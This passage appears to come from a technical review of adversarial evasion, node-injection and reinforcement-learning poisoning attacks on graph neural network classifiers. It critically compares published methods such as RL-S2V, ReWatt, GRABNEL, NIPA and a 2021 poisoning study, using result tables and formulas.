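| None | – | 93.20 | 99.07 | 92.60 | 97.93 | 94.60 |
| Random edits | nothing | 78.73 | 97.67 | 73.60 | 85.73 | 74.47 |
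| GradArgmax | gradients | 69.47 | 97.67 | 73.93 | 75.47 | 72.00 |
| Genetic algorithm | confidence scores | 39.87 | 85.87 | 59.53 | 42.48 | 65.47 |
| RL-S2V | labels | 42.93 | 91.27 | 61.00 | 49.47 | 66.07 |

On graphs of 40–50 nodes with $K = 2$, the gradient attack left accuracy at 73.93%, no better than random edits (73.60%), while RL-S2V reduced it to 61.00%. The genetic algorithm reduced it to 59.53% and beat RL-S2V by 0.6 to 7 points in all twelve combinations of graph size and network depth tested, though it had access to more information.

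On graphs of 40–50 nodes, the classifier with five rounds of message passing was more accurate on clean graphs than the one with two, but RL-S2V did more damage to it. On the smallest graphs, the five-round classifier was hard to attack, perhaps because five rounds are enough to reach across most of a 20-node graph. The agent's edits suggest that the classifiers had not fully learned to follow connections. In two examples, the agent added an edge between nodes four steps apart. This left the number of connected components unchanged, but it changed the prediction of a classifier with four rounds of message passing.

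The second part of the experiment better shows how useful a trained policy is. After learning on the first test set, the agent edited 150 new graphs without sending any of them to the classifier. On graphs of 40–50 nodes with $K = 2$, its edits lowered accuracy from 94.67% to 58.67%, while random edits lowered it to 75.33%. Given a sampling error of about 4 points on 150 graphs, the agent did about as well as it had on the graphs it trained on. Dai, Li and colleagues infer that the classifier makes consistent mistakes, which an attacker can learn once and exploit again. But both test sets came from the same random generator, and real datasets are rarely so uniform.

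The node classification experiment gives some idea of how RL-S2V performs on real data. The attacker could delete one edge near a target node, so the researchers could find the best possible attack by trying every deletion. On the Cora citation network, RL-S2V lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 71.2% when it could query the classifier, and the exhaustive attack lowered it to 70.7%. On new nodes without queries, RL-S2V lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, a little over half of the drop from the exhaustive attack, which reached 70.8%.

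Training the agent takes a lot of computation. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) used RL-S2V as a baseline and trained it for 100,000 steps on each dataset at each budget up to five.

### ReWatt: moving an edge instead of adding one

Adding or deleting an edge changes the number of edges in the graph, and deleting one can split the graph in two. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed a subtler edit in *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring*. The attacker picks a node, one of its neighbours, and a third node two steps from the first, then deletes the edge between the first two and adds an edge between the first and third.

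The moved bond that turned ethanol into dimethyl ether is a rewiring of this kind. It kept the numbers of atoms and bonds the same but produced a different substance, so a rewiring is not always subtle. Ma and colleagues avoided chemical datasets because rewiring can make a molecule invalid. They tested on social networks instead, where they judged small changes unlikely to produce an abnormal structure.

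Part of their argument for rewiring uses the Laplacian, the matrix that has each node's degree on the diagonal and −1 for each edge. Its eigenvalues describe how well connected the graph is; in particular, a larger second-smallest eigenvalue means that the graph is harder to separate into pieces. The later version of the work, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Adversarial Attack via Rewiring*, gives the change in the $i$-th eigenvalue as

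$$\Delta\lambda_i = (x_i[\text{first}] - x_i[\text{third}])^2 - (x_i[\text{first}] - x_i[\text{second}])^2$$

where $x_i$ is the eigenvector, which has one entry per node. For the smaller eigenvalues, nearby nodes have similar entries. Moving an edge to a node two steps away should then change these eigenvalues less than joining two distant nodes would.

The formula is a first-order approximation, and moving one edge in a small graph is a large change. For the three-atom chain, it predicts that the second eigenvalue will rise from 1 to 2.5, but the eigenvalue stays at 1 because the result is another chain of three. The effect was clearer on real data. Reddit threads that ReWatt successfully attacked had an average of 2.6 components before the attack and 3.02 after it. Adding and deleting the same number of edges instead raised the average to 5.2.

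The agent that chooses the rewirings, called ReWatt, also sees only labels. Its policy splits the choice into three steps:

$$p(a_t \mid s_t) = p_{\text{edge}}(e_t \mid s_t)\; p_{\text{first}}(v_1 \mid e_t, s_t)\; p_{\text{third}}(v_3 \mid v_1, e_t, s_t)$$

The agent picks an existing edge, chooses which of its two nodes to keep, and replaces the edge with one that connects that node to a new one two steps away. A GNN computes the node vectors, and a separate small network turns them into probabilities at each step. The agent is trained with the policy gradient, which makes sequences of actions more probable if they earned a high reward.

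The reward differs from RL-S2V's. The agent gets 1 when the label changes, which ends the episode, and $-1/K$ for each rewiring that leaves the label unchanged, where $K$ is the budget, set to a fixed percentage of the graph's edges. For example, a 1% limit on a thread with 500 edges allows five rewirings, with a penalty of 0.2 for each one that fails. Success on the third rewiring gives a total reward of $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, and failure after all five gives −1. This scaling makes the total penalty for complete failure the same for every graph. A version with a fixed penalty of 0.5 did worse, probably because the total penalty then grows with the size of the graph and outweighs the reward for success.

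Ma and colleagues attacked a three-round GNN with max pooling. They used part of each dataset to train the classifier, another part to train the agent, and the rest to test the agent. In REDDIT-MULTI-12K, the classifier matches discussion threads to their forums. IMDB-MULTI is like IMDB-BINARY but has three film genres. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rates (%) for the three budgets in order. One rewiring changes two edges, so the researchers gave RL-S2V twice as many edits.

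| Attack | Budgets | REDDIT-MULTI-12K | IMDB-MULTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-S2V | 2, 4, 6 edge flips | 9.5, 18.5, 21.1 | 2.0, 6.0, 3.3 |
| ReWatt | 1, 2, 3 rewirings | 14.4, 21.6, 23.4 | 23.0, 23.3, 23.3 |
| Random rewiring | 1%, 2%, 3% of edges | 10.3, 15.7, 21.6 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.7 |
| ReWatt | 1%, 2%, 3% of edges | 25.2, 32.9, 38.7 | 23.0, 23.0, 23.3 |

ReWatt beat random rewiring by a wide margin on both datasets. Its lead over RL-S2V is harder to interpret. On IMDB-MULTI, RL-S2V did hardly better than chance, and its success rate fell when its budget rose from four flips to six. A larger budget can't make the best available attack worse, so RL-S2V was probably trained badly. On a third dataset, REDDIT-MULTI-5K, the two agents had identical success rates at the two larger budgets (16.9% and 18.0%). ReWatt led only at the smallest budget, 9.0% to 4.5%, a difference of four or five graphs in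 a test set of about 100.

Removing the restriction to nodes two steps away raised ReWatt's success rate on REDDIT-MULTI-12K with the 3% budget from 38.7% to 42.8%.

### Bayesian optimisation without a trained policy

RL-S2V and ReWatt both need a supply of graphs to practise on, and many queries to the classifier, before they attack anything. Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, argue that this is unrealistic. A real attacker may have no such practice set, and a long run of queries costs money and risks detection. Their method, GRABNEL, starts afresh on each graph. It does need the classifier's confidence scores, from which it computes an attack loss:

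$$L_{\text{attack}} = \max_{t \neq y} \log f(G')_t - \log f(G')_y$$

Here $f(G')_t$ is the classifier's score for label $t$ on the edited graph and $y$ is the correct label. The loss becomes positive when a wrong label scores higher than the correct one. Bayesian optimisation, a standard way to search when each test takes a lot of resources, works as follows.

1. Make several copies of the graph, flip one random node pair in each, and query the classifier with them.
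2. Describe each copy by counts. Count each type of node, then give every node a new type that combines its own type with those of its neighbours, and count these too. Ethanol has two carbons and one oxygen, as does dimethyl ether, but only ethanol has a carbon whose neighbours are a carbon and an oxygen.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the attack loss from the counts and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
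4. Run a genetic algorithm to find flips that might improve on the best result so far, consulting the regression instead of the classifier.
5. Query the classifier with the five most promising copies, refit the regression, and repeat.
6. Once the queries for this stage run out, keep the most damaging flip and start on the next one. Stop if the label changes.

Wan and colleagues call the regression a surrogate, but it is much more limited than the surrogate models used in poisoning attacks. It predicts only how edits to one graph affect one classifier's loss.

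In the main experiments, the flip budget was 3% of the squared number of nodes, with 40 queries per allowed flip. That comes to about 5 flips and 200 queries per graph for IMDB-MULTI, whose graphs average 13 nodes, and about 45 flips and 1,800 queries for PROTEINS. Wan and colleagues attacked only graphs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the success rate is the proportional fall in accuracy. Against a standard GNN, GRABNEL cut accuracy on PROTEINS from 71.7% to 10.8%, a success rate of 85%. The rate was 56% on COLLAB and only 10% on IMDB-MULTI, where a white-box gradient attack did better.

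The budget for PROTEINS was very generous. An average graph in that dataset has 73 edges, so 45 flips could change much of its structure, and it is hard to be sure that the original label is still correct. Even random search reached a success rate of 73%. With a budget of about one flip for an average protein graph, GRABNEL only brought accuracy down to 52.6%.

Much of GRABNEL's strength came from committing to one flip at a time. A version that kept this step but picked its candidates at random did as well on PROTEINS as the full method, with classifier accuracy at 10.1% compared with 10.8%. The regression helped when the task was harder. With the one-flip budget, accuracy was 60.5% with random candidates and 52.6% with the full method, and on the larger COLLAB graphs it was 49.8% and 35.4%.

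### What a trained agent adds when scores are available

Confidence scores make single flips much more informative. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 and the only other label 0.3, and a flip changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The predicted label stays the same, so an attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from the query. With the scores, the attacker can see that the attack loss has risen from −0.85 to −0.41, keep the flip and build on it. RL-S2V and ReWatt have to learn the value of such intermediate steps from many complete episodes.

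Wan and colleagues compared GRABNEL, RL-S2V and random search on the component-counting task, using graphs of 15–20 nodes, a classifier with $K = 2$ and one edge edit per graph. GRABNEL could make up to 100 queries per graph and random search up to 400. GRABNEL did more damage than RL-S2V and needed orders of magnitude fewer queries in total. Random search was also a strong baseline, as expected, since a 20-node graph has only 190 node pairs and 400 tries cover most of them. The original 2018 experiment measured the gap between RL-S2V and random edits by comparing the trained agent with a single random attempt per graph.

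The Reddit results support the same conclusion, but the comparison is rough because the two groups trained their own classifiers and drew different test graphs. ReWatt changed the predicted label of 27% of REDDIT-MULTI-5K test graphs when it could rewire up to 3% of the edges. Wan and colleagues attacked a similar three-round network and allowed flips of up to 3% of the edges, which is about half as many changes because a rewiring counts as two flips. Random search succeeded on about 27% of the graphs and GRABNEL on about 47%, when both could try several hundred edited versions of each graph.

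A trained policy still has the advantage that it can attack a new graph without querying the classifier about it. Whether this saves queries overall depends on how many graphs the attacker has. If each of 100,000 training steps uses one query, RL-S2V must attack more than 1,000 graphs to use fewer queries than a method that needs 100 per graph. The advantage also matters if the classifier's owner would notice repeated queries about nearly identical graphs.

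Working from labels alone is less distinctive. *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) attacks graph classifiers by adding nodes, using only the predicted label. It builds on an earlier label-only attack that changes edges. The other possible advantage, finding edits that do damage only in combination, is still mostly theoretical. An experiment with one edit per graph can't show it, and Ma and colleagues did not compare ReWatt with an attacker that chooses its rewirings greedily.

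Researchers who test defences have not treated these agents as a standard threat. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) tests its defence of graph classifiers against three attacks, none of which uses reinforcement learning. They are GradArgmax, a second gradient method that scales better, and an attack that finds the most influential nodes and edits the edges around them.

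### Building a fake node

An attacker who can only open new accounts has to add nodes instead of editing existing edges. Wan and colleagues tested this with GRABNEL on Twitter rumours, where each graph is a chain of tweets and retweets and the classifier predicts whether the rumour is true. The attacker could add up to 5% more accounts, each with a typical number of links. GRABNEL reduced the classifier's effectiveness by about a third, and it almost always linked the fake accounts to peripheral accounts instead of the original tweet.

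Recent reinforcement-learning work has concentrated on using this kind of attack against node classifiers. The attacker connects one fake node to a target node so that the classifier mislabels the target. In the citation networks used for testing, a node's features record which words a paper contains, so the agent must choose the fake paper's words. Cora, one of these networks, has 1,433 possible words, which gives far too many combinations to try them all.

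Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, build the fake node one feature at a time. The state consists of the target's neighbourhood and the features chosen so far, and each action adds one feature. The episode ends when the classifier mislabels the target or the feature budget runs out. Since an episode can be long, a single reward at the end would tell the agent little about which features had helped. Their agent, TEANI, instead receives after every step the change in the classifier's loss on the target node:

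$$r_t = L(v, G'_{t+1}) - L(v, G'_t)$$

If the loss goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then 0.4, then 1.1, the rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.7. They add up to 0.9, the total rise in the loss, so the agent still aims at the same final result but gets feedback on each feature. TEANI adds a large bonus when the label changes. It also penalizes the fake node's features for differing from the target's, which makes the node harder to spot.

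TEANI raised the misclassification rate of a standard GNN on Cora from 18.4% to 59.7% by adding one fake node and one edge. A random fake node raised the rate to 19.5%, and the best earlier attack, a reinforcement-learning agent called G2A2C, raised it to 36.3%. TEANI's lead over G2A2C depended heavily on the architecture under attack. Against APPNP, a network that spreads predictions over longer distances, the lead was 3.1 points on Cora and only 0.5 on Citeseer.

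TEANI's reward depends on the classifier's confidence as well as its predicted label, whereas RL-S2V's reward needed only the label. TEANI therefore belongs to the same setting as GRABNEL and the genetic algorithm, but Zhao and Zhang did not include either as a baseline.

Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, use almost the same reward but measure the loss against the classifier's initial prediction, so the attacker doesn't need to know the target's true label. Their agent, TIRBA, draws all the features of the fake node at once and then chooses its edges, and the two parts of the network share information. To guide its choices, TIRBA takes the classifier's second most likely label for the target, averages the features of accessible nodes with that label, and shifts its choices towards that average.

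In tests on four citation networks and four architectures, again with one fake node and one edge, TIRBA caused the highest misclassification rate in all 16 combinations. For a standard GNN on Cora, the rate reached 63.8%, compared with 19.8% on the clean graph. On Pubmed, a network of 19,717 medical papers, the rate reached as much as 94.0% with TIRBA, but a random fake node alone pushed it above 60%.

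The same tests cast doubt on the case for reinforcement learning. A gradient method, PGD, beat the earlier agent G2A2C in 10 of the 16 combinations. TIRBA beat both, but the main comparison hardly used its sequential design. The first edge always goes to the target, so with a budget of one edge the agent has no edge left to choose and the episode is a single action. When Lan and Yuan removed components of TIRBA one by one, performance fell most without the hint about the second most likely label, which other search methods could also use. They did not test TIRBA against TEANI.

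Evolutionary methods also remain competitive. *GraphTextack* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) attacks classifiers that combine a GNN with a large language model by injecting nodes into the graph. It searches over edges and features with an evolutionary algorithm that scores each candidate by how much it disrupts local predictions and how much influence it has over the whole graph. It outperformed 12 baselines on five datasets.

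## Reinforcement-learning agents that search for a poisoned training set

RL-S2V, ReWatt and the node-injection agents learn by sending an edited graph through a classifier whose weights never change. Each reward takes one pass through the network, and the same graph always gets the same answer. An agent that poisons a training set has to wait until a model has trained on the altered data. Its reward looks like this:

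$$R = \mathrm{Acc}\left(\theta^*(D), V\right) - \mathrm{Acc}\left(\theta^*(\hat D), V\right)$$

Here $D$ is the clean training set, $\hat D$ is the altered one, $\theta^*(\cdot)$ denotes the weights that training produces, and $\mathrm{Acc}(\theta, V)$ is the fraction of graphs in a clean set $V$ that the model labels correctly.

Each reward takes a lot of computation because it requires a training run. Rewards are also noisy because accuracy varies from run to run, so the agent may be rewarded for an edit that did nothing. Altering one graph among 150 also usually shifts the trained model's accuracy very little, whereas in an evasion attack, moving one edge can flip the label that the agent is trying to change.

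Two research groups built agents for this setting, one in 2020 for node classification and one in 2021 for graph classification.

### NIPA: fake nodes with chosen labels

*Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent called NIPA, trained to poison node classifiers. The paper's example is a payment platform that predicts how risky its users are. An attacker opens fake accounts and sends friend requests to real users. Once some of them accept, the fake accounts are part of the graph on which the platform trains its model.

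The fake nodes start out unconnected, with random labels and with features close to the average of the genuine nodes. In each action, the agent picks a fake node, connects it to any other node, and chooses a label for the fake node. Letting the agent choose labels is a strong assumption, since a payment platform would normally assign risk levels itself.

NIPA extends RL-S2V's method of choosing an edge one end at a time by using a separate Q-function for each part of an action. If the attacker adds 1% more nodes to the Cora-ML citation network, there are 28 fake nodes, 2,838 nodes in total and 7 possible labels, or about 556,000 combinations. Scoring the parts separately requires 2,873 scores.

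The attacker doesn't have the victim's model, so the reward comes from a surrogate model. After every action, the surrogate trains on the poisoned graph, and the agent gets 1 if the surrogate's error rate has gone up and −1 if it hasn't. Sun and colleagues rejected the error rate itself as a reward because it might barely change between steps, which would slow learning.

Each edge that NIPA adds lowers accuracy only slightly. The edge budget is the number of fake nodes times the average degree of the clean graph. On Cora-ML, NIPA lowered accuracy by 6.4 points with 28 fake nodes and about 159 edges, or 0.04 points per edge. If the attacker measures errors on the 281 validation nodes of the researchers' split, each node accounts for 0.36 points, so it takes nine edges on average to change the prediction for one validation node. Most single edges probably change nothing and earn −1, and random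 variation between training runs determines many of the other rewards.

The plus-or-minus-one reward also ignores the size of each change. If the surrogate gets one more node wrong, then another, and then both right again, the rewards are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1 although the attack has achieved nothing. TEANI's reward, the change in loss at each step, doesn't have this problem.

The table gives the accuracy (%) of a standard GNN trained on the poisoned graph, averaged over five random splits, when the attacker adds 1% or 10% more nodes. The preferential attack links fake nodes to genuine nodes that already have many neighbours. The gradient attack starts from the graph that the preferential attack produces, because gradients can't be applied directly to nodes that have no edges yet.

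| Attack | Citeseer, 1% | Citeseer, 10% | Cora-ML, 1% | Cora-ML, 10% | Pubmed, 1% | Pubmed, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 77.3 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| Random edges | 75.8 | 71.5 | 84.0 | 75.6 | 84.9 | 77.0 |
| Preferential | 75.8 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 77.4 | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| Gradient | 71.3 | 66.9 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 84.2 | 75.5 |
| NIPA, random labels | 71.9 | 63.0 | 80.4 | 72.1 | 84.1 | 70.4 |
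| NIPA | 70.1 | 62.0 | 79.0 | 69.8 | 82.4 | 69.0 |

NIPA reduced accuracy the most in every column. With 10% more nodes, adding edges at random caused 38% to 63% as much accuracy loss as NIPA, depending on the dataset. Letting the agent choose labels as well as edges lowered accuracy by another 1 to 2 points, less than the standard deviation across the five splits. So there is good evidence that the agent learned useful edges, but only weak evidence that it learned useful labels. The baselines all assigned labels at random, so the fair comparison is with NIPA using random labels. On Citeseer with 1% more nodes, that version did slightly less damage than the gradient attack.

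NIPA was more effective when Sun and colleagues first made the clean graph sparser by deleting some of its edges at random, because each genuine node then had fewer real neighbours to outweigh a fake one. The poisoned graphs were statistically similar to the originals when there were few fake nodes, but the differences became visible when there were many. Adding 10% more nodes to Pubmed raised the number of triangles (three nodes all joined to each other) from 12,520 to about 14,900.

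### The 2021 attack on graph classification

NIPA's fake nodes influence genuine ones through message passing, which does not occur between separate training graphs. Dineen, Haque and Bielskas (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning For Data Poisoning on Graph Neural Networks*, applied reinforcement learning to poisoning graph classifiers, and to their knowledge were the first to do so. They considered ReWatt unsuitable because it makes minimal changes to one given graph. A poisoner must instead choose which training graphs to alter, but can alter them heavily if there are only a few.

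The data came from MiniGCDataset, a generator of artificial graphs in the Deep Graph Library. It produces eight types of graph, including cycles, stars, wheels, grids and complete graphs, and the classifier predicts the type. The victim model used each node's degree as its only feature, followed by two rounds of message passing and a readout that averages the node vectors.

The attack runs as follows.

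1. Train the victim on the clean training set for 70 epochs (an epoch is one pass over the training data) and record its accuracy on the test graphs.
2. Begin an episode with fresh copies of the clean graphs and the trained weights.
3. Describe every training graph by summary statistics (a mean, a maximum and a minimum) and give the descriptions of all the graphs to the agent together.
4. Let the agent choose a training graph, and insert a random subgraph of 10 nodes into it.
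5. Train the model for one more epoch on the altered training set.
6. Give the agent a reward equal to the original accuracy minus the new accuracy.
7. Return to step 3 until the agent has made ten edits, then begin the next episode.

The state in step 3 is coarse. Dineen and colleagues don't specify which quantity the mean, maximum and minimum summarise, though node degree would be a natural choice. If the state has three numbers per graph, a training set of 150 graphs becomes a list of 450 numbers, from which the agent can learn little about how the nodes in each graph are connected.

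In step 4, Dineen and colleagues list one type of action, "subgraph add", but their results have one action number for each training graph, so in effect the agent chooses only which graph to alter. The inserted subgraph is random, and each of its 45 node pairs gets an edge with probability 0.75, or about 34 edges on average. The graph keeps its label, so this is a clean-label attack. Dineen and colleagues don't explain how the new nodes connect to the old ones.

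Dineen and colleagues dropped four edits from an earlier version of the action space to keep the search small. These edits added or deleted a random node or edge. The agent then has 150 options at each step instead of tens of thousands of single edge flips.

The experiment used 150 training graphs and 30 test graphs. The agent trained for 175 episodes of ten edits each, and the researchers repeated the whole process ten times. Since an episode alters at most ten different graphs, the poisoning rate was at most 6.7%.

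### REINFORCE

The agent learns with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. Let $\pi_\phi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy, a neural network with weights $\phi$, chooses action $a$ in state $s$. An episode $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions, with total reward $R(\tau)$ and probability $P_\phi(\tau)$. Training tries to increase the expected total reward

$$J(\phi) = \sum_\tau P_\phi(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

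The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\phi J = \sum_\tau P_\phi(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\phi \log P_\phi(\tau)$$

The probability of an episode is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's choices, and the environment's responses to them. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on $\phi$. This leaves

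$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\, R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

After each episode, the agent adjusts its weights slightly in the direction inside the brackets. This makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them.

REINFORCE does not differentiate the reward, so a poisoning agent doesn't have to differentiate through the victim's training, as the meta-gradient attack does. The agent needs only a numerical reward at the end, so the victim could use any training procedure.

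In a simplified example of one update, the policy stores a preference for each of the 150 graphs and turns the preferences into probabilities with a softmax (an exponential, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1). Every graph starts with a probability of 1/150, or 0.67%. If the agent alters one graph and accuracy falls by 20 points, the reward is 0.2. With a step size of 1, that graph's preference rises by $0.2 \cdot (1 - 1/150) \approx 0.199$ and the others fall by about 0.001 each. The probability of picking the same graph again rises to 0.81%.

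Even a 20-point drop therefore changes the policy only a little, and many drops will be due to chance. Over 175 episodes the agent makes 1,750 picks. If it spread them evenly, it would pick each graph about 12 times, each time inserting a different random subgraph alongside up to nine other alterations.

The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) describes the common refinement of subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward so far, from the reward. With the average as the baseline, only actions that earn more than average become more likely. Without a baseline, graphs that earn 0.1 and 0.2 both gain probability when the agent picks them, although the first is the worse choice.

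### Results of the 2021 experiment

Dineen and colleagues compared REINFORCE with a policy that picks training graphs uniformly at random. They describe the gain from REINFORCE as "a modest improvement over random search", but report the results as plots of the reward, without stating the clean accuracy or the size of the gain. The trained agent rarely raised the victim's accuracy by accident, and did so less often than the random policy.

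They also wanted to know which graphs were worth altering, so they counted how often the agent chose each training graph and fitted a linear regression that predicts an episode's average reward from these counts. They took a large coefficient to mean that altering the graph does a lot of damage. Stars, which consist of a hub joined to every other node, were the most common type among the ten graphs with the largest coefficients. The regression accounted for 85% of the variation in reward ($r^2 = 0.85$).

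That figure is probably an artefact. The regression appears to use one data point per episode, or 175 points, to fit a coefficient for each of the 150 graphs. The counts always add up to the same total, so 149 of the coefficients are free. If the choice of graph had no effect, the expected $r^2$ would still be $149/174 \approx 0.86$. The finding about stars is therefore weak, and with eight types of graph and ten places, some type has to appear at least twice anyway.

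A second experiment used graphs about ten times larger, with 1,500 to 2,000 nodes, and left the other settings unchanged. The victim was more accurate on the clean data, and both policies did much less damage. REINFORCE again received somewhat higher rewards than random choice. This time, the coefficients had a positive sum for cycles, wheels, grids and complete graphs, but stars were not among them.

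Dineen and colleagues suggest that larger graphs let the network draw clearer boundaries between the types, which made it more robust. They didn't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the inserted subgraph still had 10 nodes and so made up a much smaller part of each graph. A star with 150 nodes has an average degree of 1.99, and inserting the subgraph raises this to about 2.28 (leaving out any edges between the two parts). For a star with 1,500 nodes, the average goes from 2.00 to 2.03. This change would barely affect a network that uses only degrees and averages over all nodes. Scaling the inserted subgraph with the graphs would have separated the two explanations.

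### How much the modest gain means

With 30 test graphs, accuracy can change only in steps of 3.3 points. If the victim labels 80% of them correctly, the sampling error is about 7 points, larger than many of the effects the agent has to detect. Averaging over ten runs reduces this error only if each run draws new test graphs.

Dineen and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, and define the reward as the accuracy lost on the test set. (The pseudocode refers to "validation accuracy", but they describe no third set.) The agent was therefore trained and evaluated on the same 30 test graphs, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Over hundreds of episodes, it could learn which alterations happen to hurt the model on those particular graphs. The random policy doesn't learn, so it lacks this advantage, and the gap between the two might be smaller on new graphs.

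The plot captions give the training set size as 180, while the text gives 150. The most likely explanation is that 180 is the total number of graphs, since the 150 training graphs and 30 test graphs add up to 180.

The reward has a more consequential problem. The pseudocode sets the reference accuracy once, at the start of the episode, so damage from an early edit counts again at every later step. If the first of the ten edits makes the model misclassify two more test graphs and the other nine change nothing, each step earns 2/30 and the total is 20/30. If the tenth edit does the same damage instead, the total is only 2/30, even though the final training set is equally poisoned.

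This reward steers the agent towards edits that work early, whereas an attacker cares only about the final training set. Updating the reference after each edit would fix this, because the rewards would then add up to the final accuracy loss. The current reward may still have one advantage, since its total divided by ten is the average damage over the episode, which is less noisy than a single measurement at the end.

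The text and the pseudocode also differ on the training in step 5. According to the text, each retraining starts from the original weights and lasts one epoch. In the pseudocode, the model carries over from one edit to the next, so by the tenth edit it has trained for ten extra epochs. If 70 epochs weren't enough to finish training, the extra ones could raise the accuracy and hide some of the damage. Read literally, the pseudocode also applies each edit to the clean training set instead of the altered one, though this is probably loose notation.

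Either way, the experiment never trained a model from scratch on the poisoned graphs, as a victim would. One more epoch of training shows only how the altered graphs change an already trained model. A model that sees them from the start might be damaged more, because it has never learned from their clean versions, or less, because it has 70 epochs to fit the 140 clean graphs. Shortened training is acceptable during the search. Zügner and Günnemann also tried shortening their surrogate's training, but they measured the final damage on fully trained models.

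Dineen and colleagues kept the victim's settings fixed and acknowledge that well-tuned, thoroughly trained networks may be harder to poison. They call their work experimental and list more baselines and real datasets such as PROTEINS as future work.

Dineen and colleagues also describe the setting as black-box, which is only partly right. The agent doesn't use the victim's weights or gradients, but every reward requires training the victim further on data the attacker chooses and then testing it. An attacker with that much access could use gradients too. Without that access, an attacker would need a surrogate model, as in NIPA, and Dineen and colleagues didn't test how well their poisoned sets carry over to another model.

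### The price of a reward

Ten edits in each of 175 episodes take 1,750 retrainings, and ten repetitions take 17,500. Each retraining lasted one epoch, so a single run took 1,750 epochs, as many as training the victim from scratch 25 times. Retraining for the full 70 epochs after every edit would have taken 122,500 epochs per run. If 70 epochs take ten seconds, that is a little under five hours per run and about two days for all ten. This would have been feasible on small artificial graphs. Dineen and colleagues worked on local machines and name retraining as a bottleneck.

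The number of retrainings grows quickly on real data. NCI1 has 4,110 molecules, so a training set with nine tenths of them has 3,699. Giving the agent 12 tries per molecule, as in 2021, would take more than 43,000 retrainings, or about a month at one minute each.

The problem is worse for NIPA because it makes more edits per episode. The software library DeepRobust has its own implementation of NIPA, which refits the classifier after each completed action. An episode on Cora-ML with 1% more nodes therefore takes 159 training runs. With 10% more nodes, an episode takes about 1,600 runs on Cora-ML and about 8,900 on Pubmed. A meta-gradient attack needs one training run per edge flip, so it could make 159 changes with the runs that the agent would use in its first episode, before it had learned anything.

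An attacker could avoid most of the training runs by giving the reward only at the end of an episode. The 2021 agent would then need 175 retrainings per run instead of 1,750. However, all ten graphs would share one reward, so the agent would need more episodes to learn which of them had mattered. An easier improvement would be to use the model's loss as the reward instead of its accuracy. Accuracy on 30 graphs can take only 31 values, but the loss also changes with small shifts in confidence.

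For a single short retraining, the attacker may not need to retrain at all. Let $g_V$ be the gradient of the victim's loss on the clean graphs used for the reward, $g_i$ the gradient of the loss on training graph $i$, and $\tilde g_i$ the same after the insertion, all at the original weights. With $N$ training graphs and one small gradient step of size $\alpha$ on all of them together, altering graph $i$ changes the loss on the clean graphs by about

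$$\Delta L_V \approx \frac{\alpha}{N}\; g_V \cdot (g_i - \tilde g_i)$$

The alteration does damage if the altered graph's gradient no longer points in the direction that helps on clean graphs. One pass over the altered graphs gives a score for all 150. The estimate requires access to the model's gradients and becomes less accurate with longer training. However, the 2021 reward came from a single epoch, where the estimate should be most accurate.

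### Did the task need an agent?

The random policy was a weak baseline because it didn't keep the best set it found. An attacker needs only one good poisoned training set, so the average quality of all the sets tried doesn't matter. An attacker could draw 175 random sets of ten graphs and keep the most damaging one. Comparing that set with the agent's best, on graphs used in neither search, would have tested whether the agent did better than random search. Darvariu and colleagues point out that well-constructed random search can be a viable alternative to reinforcement learning of this kind.

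A greedy search would also have been feasible. In each round, it inserts a subgraph into each of the 150 graphs in turn, retrains after each insertion, and keeps the most damaging alteration. Ten rounds take 1,500 retrainings, fewer than the 1,750 that the agent used in a single run. An agent might find more damaging training sets than random choice or greedy search if some alterations do damage only in combination, but the 2021 experiment provides no evidence of such combinations.

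Agents such as RL-S2V can also attack new graphs without further queries. The 2021 agent can't, because its actions are the numbers of particular training graphs, and graph 37 in one dataset is unrelated to graph 37 in another. It would have to start over on each new dataset. A policy that scored graphs by their structure could in principle learn, for example, that graphs near the boundary between two classes make good targets, and apply this to other datasets. That would justify a large number of retrainings, since the attacker would do them only once.

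If the attacker has only one dataset to poison, planning methods look like a better fit. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, doesn't need to learn a general policy. It tries out sequences of actions from the current state and explores the promising ones more often. A survey by Darvariu and colleagues describes a case from causal discovery, where the task is to find the graph of causes and effects that best explains some data. Tree search substantially outperformed a trained agent on this task, with orders of magnitude fewer evaluations of the score. A similar reduction would matter a great deal in poisoning, where every evaluation is a training run, but it is unknown whether the result would carry over.

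Dineen and colleagues proposed instead to give the agent more to decide. In a hierarchical design, one policy would choose the graph and another would choose the nodes and edges to edit, with an extra reward for changes too small for a person to notice. This would address the randomness of the inserted subgraph, but the agent would have to learn more decisions from the same noisy reward.

### Work since 2021

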